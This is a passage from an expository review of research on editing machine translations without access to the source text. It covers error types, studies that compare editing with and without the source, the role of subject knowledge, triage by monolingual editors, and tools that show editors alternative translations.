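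Outside knowledge did help to repair a sentence in the story about the American goalkeeper Keller. In the reference translation, the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the US team's and Keller's last performance in that year's tournament. In the raw output, Keller had become "kai", and the Colombian team, the United States and a "final performance" appeared together with no clear connection. One student concluded that Colombia and the United States would probably both reach the final. Another, who had the best results of the ten across both languages, understood that it was the last appearance of the United States and Keller, and even recognised the competition as the Copa América. Others made different mistakes. Koehn explains that knowledge of the world helps people piece a translation together but is sometimes not enough. Here "final performance" could mean a last appearance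 or an appearance in the final, and a reader who did not know the tournament had little basis for choosing.

Another sentence in the same story could not be repaired. In the reference, Keller has an important job but cannot win the match alone, and the US team is made up of "young guards". The raw output contained "a fist", "four young guards" and "at the beginning of the", with no visible link between them. One student changed the fist to a fight and wrote that the guards were at the beginning of their careers. Each change improved the English, but the result still had little to do with what the journalist had written.

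A sentence can read smoothly even when a number in it is wrong. The professional in Koehn's study gave Mumbai's two-day rainfall as 243 centimetres instead of 243 millimetres, and some of the students had problems with the same figure. A reader may doubt that nearly two and a half metres of rain fell in two days, but most numbers in the news can't be checked this way. If the program had written 343 millimetres, a reader could have found the error only by checking the source or another report.

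### Temnikova's ranking of difficulty

Temnikova (2010), in *Cognitive Evaluation Approach for a Controlled Language Post-Editing Experiment*, proposed an order of difficulty for ten types of machine translation error. From easiest to hardest, they are a correct word in the wrong form, a synonym in the wrong style, an incorrect word, an extra word, a missing word, a mistranslated idiom, wrong punctuation, missing punctuation, a word out of place, and a phrase out of place.

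She derived the order from psychological theories of reading and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Recognising a word and checking its ending takes little effort, because the reader only has to recall something already known. Working out how the parts of a sentence fit together takes more effort, because the reader has to keep the whole sentence in mind and relate it to the text before it. The ranking therefore starts with errors in endings and finishes with errors in the order of phrases.

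Temnikova had very little data to test the ranking. Twenty-five translation specialists had edited Google's statistical translations of two sets of English emergency instructions, each about 140 words long, into seven languages. She had rewritten one set beforehand in a simplified English designed for emergencies, and the specialists took 20% less time on average to edit its translations. One evaluator per language then classified the errors in Bulgarian, Russian and Spanish, and found no punctuation or word-order errors in the translations of the simplified text. Temnikova took this as support for her approach, but the two texts differed in more ways than one, and the comparison does not show that any particular type of error takes longer to correct. She also concluded that the ranking should differ between languages. The Russian output, for example, had no word-order errors, since Russian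 allows many orders that English does not.

Koponen and three colleagues tested the ranking more directly in 2012, on ordinary post-editing from English into Spanish. They compared sentences that were slow to edit with quick ones of similar length and with a similar number of changes, 64 sentences in all. The slow sentences had more mistranslated idioms, missing words and misplaced phrases, which fits the ranking. Wrong punctuation, which Temnikova placed seventh of ten, appeared only in the quick sentences. The quick sentences also had more extra words, usually small ones such as articles.

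Temnikova's ranking fits monolingual editing less well. In Krings's experiments, as summarised by Koponen, editors working without the source corrected more than 90% of the errors in word order and punctuation, which fill the four hardest places in the ranking. They corrected only 54% of the errors in which a word had become the wrong part of speech, such as a verb turned into a noun. Temnikova has no separate category for these errors, so Koponen and Salmi had to add one, along with categories for typing errors and untranslated words.

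One of the Finnish sentences shows why a change in part of speech does so much damage. A researcher had based her work partly on "asking people to keep logbooks". The rule-based system translated "asking" as a noun and "people" as a verb, producing something like "the asking populates". None of the students guessed what the researcher had done. The sentence had ten errors, so this one can't fully explain their failure, but the verb gives readers no sign that the original referred to people.

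Wrong endings, supposedly the easiest errors to correct, caused some of the worst failures in Finnish. In the spider sentence, the ending was redundant. In the sentence about climate change and Britain's inhabitants, the ending determined who was responsible for what, and with the wrong one, half the group found no meaning and others found a false one. English often expresses such relations through word order, as in the Helen and Monica example, where a single misplaced word would be very hard to correct. This may explain why the type of error alone is a poor guide to whether it can be repaired. An ending or a word's position is easy to restore only when the rest of the sentence gives the same information.

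An error can be hard to repair because it takes effort or because information is missing. Temnikova ranked errors by the mental effort they require, but the specialists whose work she used were correcting translations from English and did not have to guess at a hidden source text. An editor who can read the source can supply a missing word in a moment, but a monolingual editor cannot recover ten missing words about free and cheap calls by thinking harder. A misplaced phrase may take more concentration to fix, but all its words are still there to rearrange.

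The Finnish study gives mixed evidence on how hard word-order errors are to correct. Koponen and Salmi list them among the hardest errors, along with missing words and idioms, and report that the easiest sentences had no word-order errors. Yet their analysis of the factory sentence, which all 12 students got right, includes one. In her dissertation a year later, Koponen wrote that word order had been neither particularly easy nor particularly difficult, perhaps because Finnish word order is fairly free. The difficulty of punctuation errors is also unclear. The students corrected punctuation successfully when it was the only thing wrong with a sentence, but left many other punctuation errors in place. Koponen notes that it is hard to know whether they could not correct these errors, did not notice them or did not think them important.

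### Noticing errors in newer output

Almost all the evidence so far comes from programs whose errors showed up as bad grammar. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* tested error detection but not repair, using February 2024 output from the free versions of Microsoft's translator and DeepL. Four professional translators marked errors in Brazilian Portuguese versions of English travel reviews and eBay help pages, first seeing only the Portuguese and then, a week later, seeing it beside the English. The researchers judged that a reader could detect 325 of the 333 reported errors from the Portuguese alone, including 143 of the 149 major ones.

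Context exposed many of the errors. Portuguese has different words for the wall of a room (*parede*), the wall around a property (*muro*) and the wall of a fortress (*muralha*). One program used all three in its translation of a review of the Great Wall of China. A reader who knows what the Great Wall is can notice the inconsistency and choose the right word. A reader can also notice and correct a masculine pronoun that refers to Notre-Dame, because the Portuguese word for cathedral is feminine.

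The 98% measures what a reader could detect in principle, and an actual reader may detect much less. On the Microsoft output that the translators assessed by itself, one translator marked 6 errors without the source and 17 with it, while another marked 46 and 48. The averages were 24 without the source and 29 with it, but for major errors they were 11 without it and 9 with it. Perhaps some passages that looked seriously wrong in Portuguese proved acceptable when the translators could see the English. An editor who acted on such a false alarm would damage a correct sentence, as the Finnish students did in 60 cases.

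The translators' knowledge of English probably helped them too. The 333 errors also exclude any that none of the translators reported, even with the source. Six of the eight errors that the researchers judged undetectable counted as major, compared with fewer than half of the detectable ones.

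## What the same task looks like with and without the source

Koehn's students and the Finnish students all worked without a usable source text, so their results don't show how much of their failure came from lacking it and how much from poor raw output or inexperience. Comparing them with professional translators doesn't separate these causes either, because the professionals were more skilled and could also read the source. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to give similar editors similar raw output and show the original to only some of them. Few studies have done this, and in most of those something else also differed between the two conditions.

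Hans Krings compared post-editing with and without the source in a German postdoctoral thesis of 1994, published in English in 2001 as *Repairing Texts*. He had groups of translators post-edit instructional texts, some with the source and some without, and comment as they worked. The raw output came from SYSTRAN and METAL, two mainly rule-based systems, and the languages were German, English and French. The publisher, Kent State University Press, presents the book as a challenge to the idea that monolingual staff could greatly reduce the cost of post-editing. Krings was looking for hypotheses that others could test. His editors without the source corrected most word-order errors but only about half of the errors in part of speech.

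### Forum users with and without the English

For *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content* (2013), Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien recruited four German and four French speakers from the support forums for Norton, Symantec's security program, to edit statistical machine translations of English posts. Each task was about 140 words long and consisted of a question, its subject line and the answer that had solved the problem. The editors did eight tasks with only the raw output and four with the English beside it. One German speaker dropped out after the tasks without the source. The editors were not monolingual, and rated their English between 2 and 5 on a five-point scale.

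Two of the researchers, one for each language, scored every segment (usually a sentence) from 0 to 4 for fluency, comprehensibility and adequacy, before and after editing. The table gives the percentage of segments whose score rose and, after the slash, the percentage whose score fell.

| Editors | Fluency | Comprehensibility | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, without the source | 67 / 12 | 57 / 13 | 43 / 28 |
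| German, with the source | 70 / 14 | 64 / 13 | 56 / 20 |
| French, without the source | 63 / 17 | 49 / 26 | 67 / 15 |
| French, with the source | 63 / 10 | 63 / 11 | 64 / 11 |

As one would expect, seeing the English made little difference to fluency in the German results, but adequacy improved in 13 percentage points more of the segments than without it. For the French editors, the source made no difference to adequacy but seemed to help with comprehensibility. This is strange, since a reader doesn't need the English to tell whether a French sentence makes sense. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the French editors knew the Norton products better, or that their English had less influence on the results, but the only evidence they had about the editors' skills was the editors' own ratings.

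Other differences between the two conditions could have produced the German gap or hidden a French one. The conditions used different texts. Mitchell and colleagues grouped the posts by length, vocabulary and similar features to make the two sets alike, but acknowledged that this could not guarantee a fair comparison. The instructions also differed. Editors without the source had to make the text clearer and more fluent according to their own interpretation, while editors with the source had to aim for the correct meaning without omitting or adding anything. The raters were not blind to the conditions either, because one of them was running the study.

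The comparison is even less balanced because the German editor who dropped out contributed only to the figures without the source. This editor had the weakest English of the four, claimed little knowledge of Norton, and improved the adequacy of only 13% of the segments, compared with 24%, 51% and 53% for the others. Part of the German gap therefore comes from differences between the editors.

The percentages are also uncertain. When Mitchell and colleagues broke the German results down by editor, no editor had lowered the adequacy of more than 15% of the segments. Yet their overall figures are 28% without the source and 20% with it, which is impossible if they counted the same way both times. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they do say the sample was too small for reliable significance tests.

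In one example, a forum user had written "Thats what I was after", and the machine translation into German meant roughly "This, what I after". Three editors left the translation unchanged. The fourth changed it to a German sentence meaning "That's what I thought, at least". This edit raised the fluency score from 1 to 4 and the comprehensibility score from 0 to 4, but lowered the adequacy score from 1 to 0.

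Having the English did not always prevent such mistakes. Another user asked whether anyone had an idea where he or his wife might have picked up "these fun things". An editor who could see the English turned the question into "No idea where my wife got those things from". Mitchell and colleagues thought this editor had not fully understood the English.

### A second attempt with the Norton forums

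The pilot was part of the ACCEPT project, whose final study of forum posts removed two of these weaknesses. Germann, Mitchell and Roguet (2014), in *Data and report from user studies on monolingual post-editing*, recruited 13 editors from among forum members and Symantec employees. Everyone working in the same direction, English to French or French to English, edited the same 30 segments. Three forum users with advanced or native skills in both languages then scored the results from 1 to 4, without knowing who or what had produced each version. This time, though, different people worked with and without the source, in groups of three or four.

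| Average score | Raw output | Editors without the source | Editors with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 3.09 | 3.13, 3.15, 3.19 | 3.51, 3.52, 3.73 |
| French to English | 3.13 | 3.04, 3.10, 3.38, 3.52 | 3.17, 3.56, 3.60 |

Germann and colleagues state clearly in their analysis that the editors who saw the source scored higher on average, though one line of the report swaps the names of the two conditions.

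In French, every editor who had the English source did better than every editor who didn't, and those without it barely improved on the raw output. This is good evidence that the source helps, but not conclusive, because the three editors who had it would take the top three places by chance one time in twenty. The result contradicts the pilot, where the source did not help with adequacy in French. The pilot mostly compared the same people on different texts, while the later study compared different people on the same texts. I trust the later study more, mainly because its raters did not know which version they were scoring.

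In English, the two groups' scores overlapped. One editor without the source scored 3.52, nearly as high as the best two with it, while two others scored slightly below the raw output they had edited. Germann and colleagues took the 3.52 as confirmation that monolingual post-editing is useful when the editor has enough language skill and subject knowledge. They measured neither, so their explanation for this one editor's score is a guess.

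Editors without the source also made fewer changes, about 15 edits per 100 words in French and 13 in English, compared with 19 and 20 for editors who had it. Germann and colleagues suspect that the editors without the source saw errors they could not correct. But the French editor who changed the most without the source, at 31 edits per 100 words, got the lowest score of the three. Editing time showed no clear pattern in either direction.

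The project's other comparison seems to favour working without the source, but the editors without it started from the output of an improved translation system, and those with it from the output of an older one. Sixteen paid editors in Edinburgh, most of them students, corrected English translations of two French documents, a Doctors Without Borders report on cholera in Haiti and a manual on baby massage, without seeing the French. Judges with a reference translation then compared 105 of their segments with versions by editors who had the French. They preferred the version made without the source in 45 cases and the version made with it in 29, and found the other 31 about equal. The better system may have outweighed the missing source. Germann and colleagues still concluded that monolingual post-editing can match bilingual post-editing where machine translation is good to begin with, which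 is plausible but was not tested by either experiment.

In the previous year's studies, editors who knew at least some of the source language had very strongly preferred to see the source text. When the organisers assigned some of the French-speaking volunteers to edit the medical texts without the source, all of them switched to editing with it.

### Twenty-four translators and six short texts

Nitzke avoided most of these problems by having the same people do every task. Each of her 24 participants translated two English texts into German from scratch and edited two machine translations with the source and two without it. She rotated the texts so that each appeared equally often in each task, which means neither easier texts nor better editors can explain the differences. The texts were newspaper articles and pieces on sociology, 100 to 148 words long. The machine translations came from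 Google Translate in 2012, when it was still a statistical system.

| Average errors per text | Edited without the source | Edited with the source | Translated from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| Content errors | 2.23 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

Without the source, participants made roughly one content error for every 45 to 66 words, about seven times as many as with it. Nitzke reports no significance test for this comparison, but the gap is about ten times its standard error if each text counts as a separate observation, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Nearly all of these errors (on average, 1.95 of 2.23) were wrong information, while additions and omissions were rare. Participants made twice as many content errors when translating from scratch as when editing with the source. Nitzke thinks this may be because people translate more freely when they start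 with an empty page.

The surface error totals favor the editors who worked without the source, because they typed far less (about 306 tokens per session, compared with 1,117 for translation from scratch) and so had fewer chances to mistype. The software had no spell checker, and many of the errors in the other two tasks were probably typing mistakes. The similar totals therefore don't show whether editors without the source wrote German more or less carefully than the others.

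Nitzke's examples show that a sentence can read well and still contain a large content error. One English text said that China kept close links with the Sudanese government, which included a minister whom the International Criminal Court in The Hague had charged with crimes against humanity. In one editor's German version, the court had invited the government to a ministerial meeting about human rights violations. The editor kept the minister, the court and the crimes but connected them wrongly, making an accused government look respectable. A reader who did not follow the news from Sudan would have had no reason to doubt it.

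Another editor wrote that hunter-gatherer societies rarely have tourist guides, office workers or artisans, where the English source had "full-time leaders" and "bureaucrats". The German word *Führer* can mean a leader or a guide, which may explain the tourist guides. In this case, a reader would at least wonder why the text mentioned them.

Nitzke classes some other errors as minor. In the English source of one text, hospital staff might have considered a murderer's victims a burden, but one editor wrote that the murderer considered them a burden. In another, Steven Spielberg pulled out of the Beijing Olympics in a gesture "sure to rattle the Chinese Government", which became a "much-noticed gesture" in an editor's version. This second error is arguably worse than Nitzke allows, because the German sentence uses the verb *abreisen*, which means to leave a place. Spielberg had resigned as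 an artistic adviser months before the Games, but the German implies that he travelled home from them.

Čulo, Nitzke and two colleagues had already discussed examples from the same data in 2014. Editors without the source handled idiom, consistent vocabulary and word order well, but not an example that depended on preserving the meaning.

Nitzke detected no link between participants' experience and the number of errors they made. She gave each participant one point for every year of translation studies and two for every year of professional work, which produced scores from 2 to 45. This score's correlation with the number of errors was −0.06 for content errors and 0.01 for surface errors. With 44 edited texts, she could have missed a modest effect. Still, it makes sense that experience would help little, because much of a translator's skill lies in understanding the source. Only a third of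 the participants had ever done post-editing, even with the source. Professionals and non-professionals were both less satisfied with their work when they had not seen the English, and the professionals were the less satisfied group.

Nitzke concluded that texts edited without the source are unfit for publication but could serve in most cases for gathering information. The second claim is hard to accept for a text like the one about Sudan, because someone gathering information can tolerate awkward German but not a false statement about a government and a war crimes court.

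### What the editors looked up

The participants could use the internet freely, and Nitzke recorded their screens. In 51% of the sessions without the source they looked nothing up, compared with 19% of the sessions in which they translated from scratch. This may be partly because a content error hidden in ordinary German gives an editor nothing to search for. When they did look something up without the source, they averaged 2.7 searches for each difficult word or phrase, compared with 1.5 in the other two tasks.

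Of their 163 searches, 101 were in bilingual dictionaries, even though they could see only the German text. They guessed which English word had produced an odd German one, then checked what else the English word could mean. In 18 cases they used a translation program, usually to turn the German back into English. They also used search engines (21 cases) and encyclopedias (11), and three participants read news articles about the same events without finding the originals.

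An editor with no English could not have used the dictionaries in this way. The Edinburgh editors relied on a different kind of search that needs no French. Several looked up "Plumpy'Nut", the brand name of a peanut paste for treating severe malnutrition, and many checked the acronyms in the cholera report. Such searches work for products and organisations with a public presence, but Nitzke's editor could not have used them to find out whose burden the hospital patients were.

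### Editors who have the source but neglect it

The difference between 2.23 and 0.30 content errors depends on people reading the source when they have it. In *Source or Target First?* (2022), Volkart, Girletti and colleagues tested whether reading order matters. Twenty master's students in Geneva, all of whom knew English, edited French or Italian translations of a magazine article of about 540 words. DeepL, a neural system, produced the translations in February 2020. For half of the article, the software showed the English sentence first and the students had to click to see the translation. For the other half, it showed the translation first and they had to click to see the English.

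When the English source came first, the students spent an average of 4.2 seconds on it before opening the translation, about as long as it takes to read a sentence. When the translation came first, they spent 57.8 seconds on it before opening the English. Screen recordings showed that most had begun to edit or look things up by then, and some had finished the sentence. Volkart and colleagues concluded that students who are not made to read the source first come close to doing monolingual post-editing.

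In either order, the students corrected about half of the errors their teachers had marked, 50.5% when the English came first and 50.0% when it came second. The data are compatible with a benefit of up to about seven percentage points from reading the English first, but not with a large one. Students who began with the English made slightly more changes the teachers had not asked for, and both orders took about the same time.

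These results have two possible explanations. Looking at the English late may work as well as looking at it early, since students who edited first could still compare the two sentences afterwards. Or four seconds with the English may help little, because reading a sentence is not the same as checking a translation against it. Volkart and colleagues did not measure how carefully the students compared the two. Neglect of the source also cannot explain all the missed errors, because the teachers marked everything they would have corrected in a student's own translation, which presumably included faults visible in the French or Italian alone.

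The interface also exaggerated the effect, since translators normally see both texts side by side. But Volkart and colleagues cite several studies, some using eye-tracking, in which post-editors mostly looked at the machine translation first and paid less attention to the source than people translating from scratch. They also cite a 2021 survey of post-editing teachers in which half gave no clear advice on which text to read first, a third recommended the source and a fifth the translation.

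Students still miss many errors in the output of newer systems. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5.0 translate an English newspaper editorial about the European Union into French twice, once with a simple instruction and once with a request for varied, natural French that did not copy English structures. Twelve master's students then post-edited one version each. The six with the plainer version left 49.2% of its errors untouched, and the six with the more idiomatic one left 70.8%. With only six students in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but even the group with the plainer version missed about the same share of errors as the students in Geneva.

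Scourneau and De Faria Pires did not record where the students looked, so they can't tell whether the students skipped the English or read it and noticed nothing. In one example, the editorial mentioned a war "that has horrified European populations", but the idiomatic French version said only that the war had deeply shocked public opinion. Three of the six students did not put "European" back. They may not have checked the English, or may have thought the word unnecessary because the same French sentence had already mentioned the European response to the war.

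## Subject knowledge and knowing when to ask for help

An editor without the source can still check whether a sentence makes sense in its field. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich et al., 2026) describes errors that radiologists found by comparing DeepL's English translations of German radiology reports with the originals. DeepL turned *Mehrsklerosierung*, increased hardening of tissue such as bone, into "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. A radiologist with no German might well have caught this, since multiple sclerosis would make no sense in a report on a knee. DeepL also confused a joint between the bones of a finger or toe with the joint at the base of a toe. Either joint can be diseased, so knowing radiology might not be enough to catch that mistake.

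Subject knowledge can replace the source text only where it leaves one possible reading. Elsewhere, the editor has to notice that more than one reading is possible and ask someone who can read the original. The differences between Koehn's news stories and the results from the Norton forums weakly suggested that knowing the subject helps, but nobody had tested how well those editors knew it.

### An expert with no French

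After their Russian experiment, Schwartz and colleagues suggested that monolingual editors would do best on texts from their own field. Schwartz then tried this with one editor, a native English speaker who knew no French, and one scientific article by the French researcher Laurent Besacier. The article described an attempt to translate an essay by the American novelist Richard Powers into French by machine translation and post-editing, so the field the editor had to know was machine translation. Schwartz divided the article into 241 segments, mostly sentences but also headings, table entries and footnotes.

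For each segment, the editor saw the output of two statistical programs, Google Translate and the open-source Moses, and a rule-based program from Systran. The editor typed a fluent English version, starting from any of the three or combining them, then gave the segment one of four confidence labels, considering whether it fitted the surrounding text and the article as a whole. A bilingual post-editor dealt with every segment that the editor doubted.

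Finally, a bilingual judge who had not worked on the translation compared all 241 segments with the French. The judge used the scale from the Russian study, but the highest score was 10, for a segment that kept the full meaning.

| Editor's label | What happened next | Segments | Scored 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | The editor's version stood | 209 | 202 |
| Verify | The bilingual checked it | 11 | 10 |
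| Partially unsure | The bilingual handled the doubtful part | 13 | 11 |
| Completely unsure | The bilingual edited or translated all of it | 8 | 8 |

The editor was confident of 86.7% of the segments, and the judge found 96.7% of those fully correct. (Schwartz gives 96.5%, but 202 out of 209 is 96.7%.)

### The seven confident mistakes

Six of the seven other segments scored 8, which meant that most of the meaning was there, and one scored 6. The most worrying for anyone who wants to rely on such an editor is a sentence near the beginning. Besacier had written that current techniques make it possible to produce translations whose quality keeps rising. The English has only "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." The sentence is fluent and true, and an expert would expect to read it in such an article, so nothing in it shows that a clause is missing. The loss hardly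 matters here, but the editor's knowledge could only confirm that the English was believable, not that it matched what Besacier wrote. Schwartz does not show the raw output for this sentence, so either a program or the editor may have dropped the clause.

Subject knowledge may even have caused one of the deductions. Besacier had written that the *oeuvre*, Powers's essay, was divided into three "identical" blocks. The editor wrote that "the data" was divided into "three equal blocks". "Equal" is right, because the three parts of an essay cannot be identical, though one of the programs may have supplied the word. Schwartz blames the lower score on "the data", a term that a machine translation researcher would naturally use for a text fed to a program. Besacier evidently did not mind the term, since *Automated translation of a literary work* (Besacier and Schwartz, 2015), an English version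 of the article, also calls the essay "data".

A native speaker could see from the English alone that something was wrong in four of the other segments, yet the editor labelled all four "confident". One mentions "the profile of the player" where the French has *lecteur*, which can mean a reader or a device such as a CD player. Another has remarks "delivered in the state" instead of as they stand, and a third refers to "the most technical of the work aspects". The fourth, which scored 6, reads "The text you have successfully reproduces faithfully the content of the article by Powers". The seventh segment was a web address, and Schwartz presumes it lost marks because the English left out a stray space in the French.

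The sentence that scored 6 was a comment by Jean-Yves Pellegrin, Powers's French translator, praising the French version of the essay as faithful. It appears word for word in the published English article, and the clause missing from the other sentence is still missing there. Besacier had written the French, so he was better placed than anyone to notice the differences. Perhaps he did not compare the two versions closely, or thought the differences too small to fix.

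### What the test leaves open

Schwartz concluded that a monolingual editor who is an expert in the field can produce completely correct translations over 95% of the time. Based only on the number of segments, the true rate could be between about 93% and 98%. But that range applies only to this editor and this article, and the eight editors in the Russian study differed widely.

The test also had no editor without the expertise, so it cannot show how much the expertise contributed. In the Russian study, the bilingual judges found the full meaning in 63% of one editor's sentences. The gap between 63% and 96.7% may be partly due to subject knowledge, but the language, the programs and the kind of text also differed.

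The editor was also an unusual kind of expert. Schwartz thanks Katherine Young, a co-author of the Russian study, for the post-editing. Someone who works on machine translation knows what errors the programs make as well as what an article about them is likely to contain. A chemist editing a chemistry paper would know only the subject. Having three outputs probably helped too, because the editor could suspect an error where they disagreed. Schwartz did not test the effect of having three outputs separately from the effect of expertise.

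As in the Russian study, nobody scored the raw output, so how much the editor improved it is unknown. The only evidence is that Google's version, the closest of the three, differed from the final text by about 35 words per 100. The editor clearly rewrote a good deal, though some of the changes may have affected only the style.

Schwartz's results are also uncertain because they rely on one judge. A second judge might have scored the segments quite differently, especially the borderline ones. In Heidelberg, eight radiologists scored the same 30 translated reports from 1 to 5, and Seibold and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.078, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The radiologists' corrections were far more alike than their scores, with an average BLEU of 83 between the corrected versions, partly because they all started from the same DeepL text.

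Schwartz planned to follow up with several documents and several editors, both experts and non-experts, but no such study seems to have appeared. The nearest recent comparison used neural machine translation, and its editors could see the source. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had 16 natural language processing researchers and four translators and linguists edit French translations of English abstracts from the researchers' field. The two groups' results differed significantly, particularly in terminology and fluency, and Minder and colleagues stress the importance of subject knowledge. But they encouraged the researchers to edit abstracts of their own papers. Someone who wrote the original knows what the translation should mean without looking at the source, an advantage other experts don't have.

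### Whether editors know when they are wrong

An editor who decides which sentences to pass on to a bilingual can let an error reach readers or waste the bilingual's time on a correct sentence. Schwartz measured only the first kind of mistake, because the judge scored the 32 doubtful segments after the bilingual had dealt with them. If the editor's drafts of those segments were already as good as the rest, marking them as doubtful achieved nothing. Three of the 32 (9%) still scored below 10 after the bilingual's work, compared with 3% of the segments the editor was confident about. Perhaps the editor had picked out the harder sentences, but three cases are too few to tell.

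The experiment with Finnish students provides better evidence on both mistakes, although it was not designed for this. When the students marked a sentence "unintelligible", a label much like "completely unsure", the raw output did have the wrong meaning 94% of the time. But 48% of the sentences they treated as finished, edited or not, had the wrong meaning too. The students seldom gave up without good reason, but finishing a sentence was almost no sign that it was right. However, they had no label for guesses they doubted, and might have used one often.

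The same question matters to researchers who review medical evidence, because they often leave out trials published in languages they cannot read. *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports* (Balk, Chung and colleagues, 2013) tested Google Translate, which was then a statistical system, on ten trial reports in each of five languages. For each report, two researchers who could not read the original filled in a form about the trial's design, treatments and results, and said how confident they were in the translation. Fluent readers of the originals provided the correct answers.

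Overall, the researchers got between 76% and 79% of the answers right whatever their level of confidence. On the French reports, they did much better when they were strongly confident (94%) than when they were not (67%). On the Chinese reports, they did worse when they had moderate or strong confidence (73%) than when they had little (88%). With only ten reports per language, either pattern could be due to which trials happened to be included. Balk and colleagues suspect that the researchers could not tell whether a confusing passage was badly translated or badly written in the original.

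This is quite different from Schwartz's experiment, since the researchers rated whole articles and did not edit anything. They were not necessarily specialists in the diseases concerned, but they knew how clinical trials work, and they answered most questions about study design correctly more than 85% of the time. Their answers about the results were the least accurate. Trials follow a limited number of designs, so someone who knows them can often recognise one in a garbled description. They cannot work out in the same way by how many points a drug lowered blood pressure, since the trial was run to find that out. Subject knowledge is therefore likely to help least with whatever is new in a text, which is often the reason for translating it.

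People with no relevant knowledge may have no basis for doubting a translation. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations, and asked them which of two pictures matched each message. The researchers produced the translations with large language models and included deliberate errors in some. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". One picture showed lettering on a floor and the other showed handwritten notes stuck to a wall. Both pictures were plausible in a language museum, so visitors could not use the setting to spot the mistake.

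The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, even when the English was clumsy enough that other English speakers had noticed in earlier checks. Xiao and colleagues found that such users often relied on a translation because they could not assess it, even if they did not assume it was right. A subject expert can at least check whether a sentence is plausible in their field. But the visitors quickly judged four sentences in a museum, and someone editing a whole document would probably be more careful.

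### Triage and the objections to it

Schwartz uses the term "triage" for letting a monolingual editor decide which sentences need a bilingual. For Besacier's article, the bilingual had to deal with 32 of the 241 segments, or 13%. No one who knows French would see the other 87% before they went to readers.

Schwartz's result partly addresses Nitzke's objection that the quality of such sentences is unknown. For this editor and this article, the judge found faults in about one trusted segment in 30, and most were slight. The judge estimated that a bilingual would need about 15 minutes to correct the faulty segments. But finding them had meant comparing every segment with the French, and triage saves labour only if nobody does that. Pellegrin similarly said of Powers's essay that he could save a great deal of time by working from the French draft alone, if someone could guarantee that it contained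 no errors or omissions. Triage cannot guarantee that, even when the error rate is low.

Whether a low error rate is enough depends on how much harm an error in the text could cause, which an average error rate does not measure. Nitzke warned that specialised texts carry too great a risk of injury or material damage to be proofread without the source, even by experts in the field. The seven faults in Besacier's article could at worst puzzle a reader, while a radiology report that names the wrong joint could lead to treatment of the wrong one.

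Schwartz did not measure the uneven style and lost context that Nitzke also expected, but Besacier's work on the essay suggests that both worries are reasonable. A student post-edited the machine translation segment by segment in about 15 hours. Besacier and Schwartz found the result so uneven that the student and a second reviewer spent another ten hours revising it. A bilingual who sees only scattered sentences will probably not do better than a student who worked through the whole text, but a scientific article can tolerate more unevenness than a literary essay.

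The evidence is weakest on cost. Schwartz reports neither how long the editor worked nor how long the bilingual spent on the 32 segments, so nobody can compare the total cost with the price of an ordinary translation. The original proposal was also to have "less highly skilled" monolingual editors relieve more highly skilled bilinguals, but Schwartz's test used an expert.

Software might also decide which sentences a bilingual needs to check. Seibold and colleagues tried several automatic methods, including two large language models acting as judges, on the 30 reports that all eight radiologists had scored. None could reliably pick out the reports that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. A model trained on the radiologists' corrections did somewhat better at locating the passages that most of them had changed, scoring 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.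 Because the model processes the German as well as the English, it could in principle flag an error that can't be detected from the English alone, such as the wrong joint.

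## Tools that give the editor part of the source's meaning

To correct a passage flagged as possibly wrong, an editor who can't read the source needs some of its meaning. Researchers have offered such editors alternative translations from the translation program, a dictionary and grammatical analysis of the source sentence, help from people who speak only the source language and, more recently, comments and questions written by language models. Some of these aids rely on the translation program and can repeat its mistakes, while others draw on the source sentence independently.

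### The program's second choices

A statistical system considers up to 20 candidate translations for each phrase of the source sentence and searches for the combination with the best score. Raw output shows only that combination. Koehn's software showed the students up to ten candidates for each word or phrase, ranked and coloured by probability, and they could click one to add it to the translation. It also suggested the next few words of the sentence, and made a new suggestion whenever the student typed something different.

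The lists resemble the columns of alternatives that Bar-Hillel wanted the machine to print in 1951, except that Koehn's software ranked them. They should help most when a word has two meanings and the program chose the wrong one, because the right one is probably further down the list. They could also reveal a dropped word. In the sentence about the tablets, *nicht* would probably have had its own list with "not" near the top. But the lists cannot contain a translation that the program never learned, because the candidates come from the same data as the raw output. Koehn concluded that the students who wrote "Qiang Zhuo" could not have corrected the name, because "Johndroe" was not among their choices.

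The table gives the percentage of sentences that Koehn's judges accepted, first when the students had only the raw output and then when they had the suggestions.

| Sentences | Raw output only | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, all | 35% | 34% |
| Chinese, all | 26% | 30% |
| Chinese, up to 15 words | 48% | 21% |
| Chinese, 16 to 30 words | 25% | 32% |
| Chinese, over 30 words | 17% | 33% |

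The overall gain on Chinese is only four percentage points, and the scores with and without suggestions each have a margin of error of about four points. The gain on long Chinese sentences is too large to dismiss in the same way, but much of it may come from a single story. That story, about a goalkeeper's retirement, had the longest sentences of the four Chinese stories, about 37 words on average. Students got 36% of its sentences right with the suggestions and 12% without. On the other three stories, the suggestions raised one score by eight points and lowered the other two by six and two points.

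Its raw output was also badly muddled, and Koehn thought editors had no chance with some of its sentences, especially when they had only the raw output. Building a sentence from phrases may be easier than untangling one that makes no sense. However, the raw output of the story about the Indian rains had an even lower BLEU score, and the suggestions did not help there.

Koehn does not explain why the suggestions more than halved the score on short Chinese sentences. Perhaps some students abandoned a good translation because the list offered so many others. The students received the phrase lists and the sentence completions together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a review of research on how people use translation programs, cites Koehn's study among the evidence that monolingual users can revise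 a translation when they have background knowledge or translation options, but the students revised translations about as well without the options.

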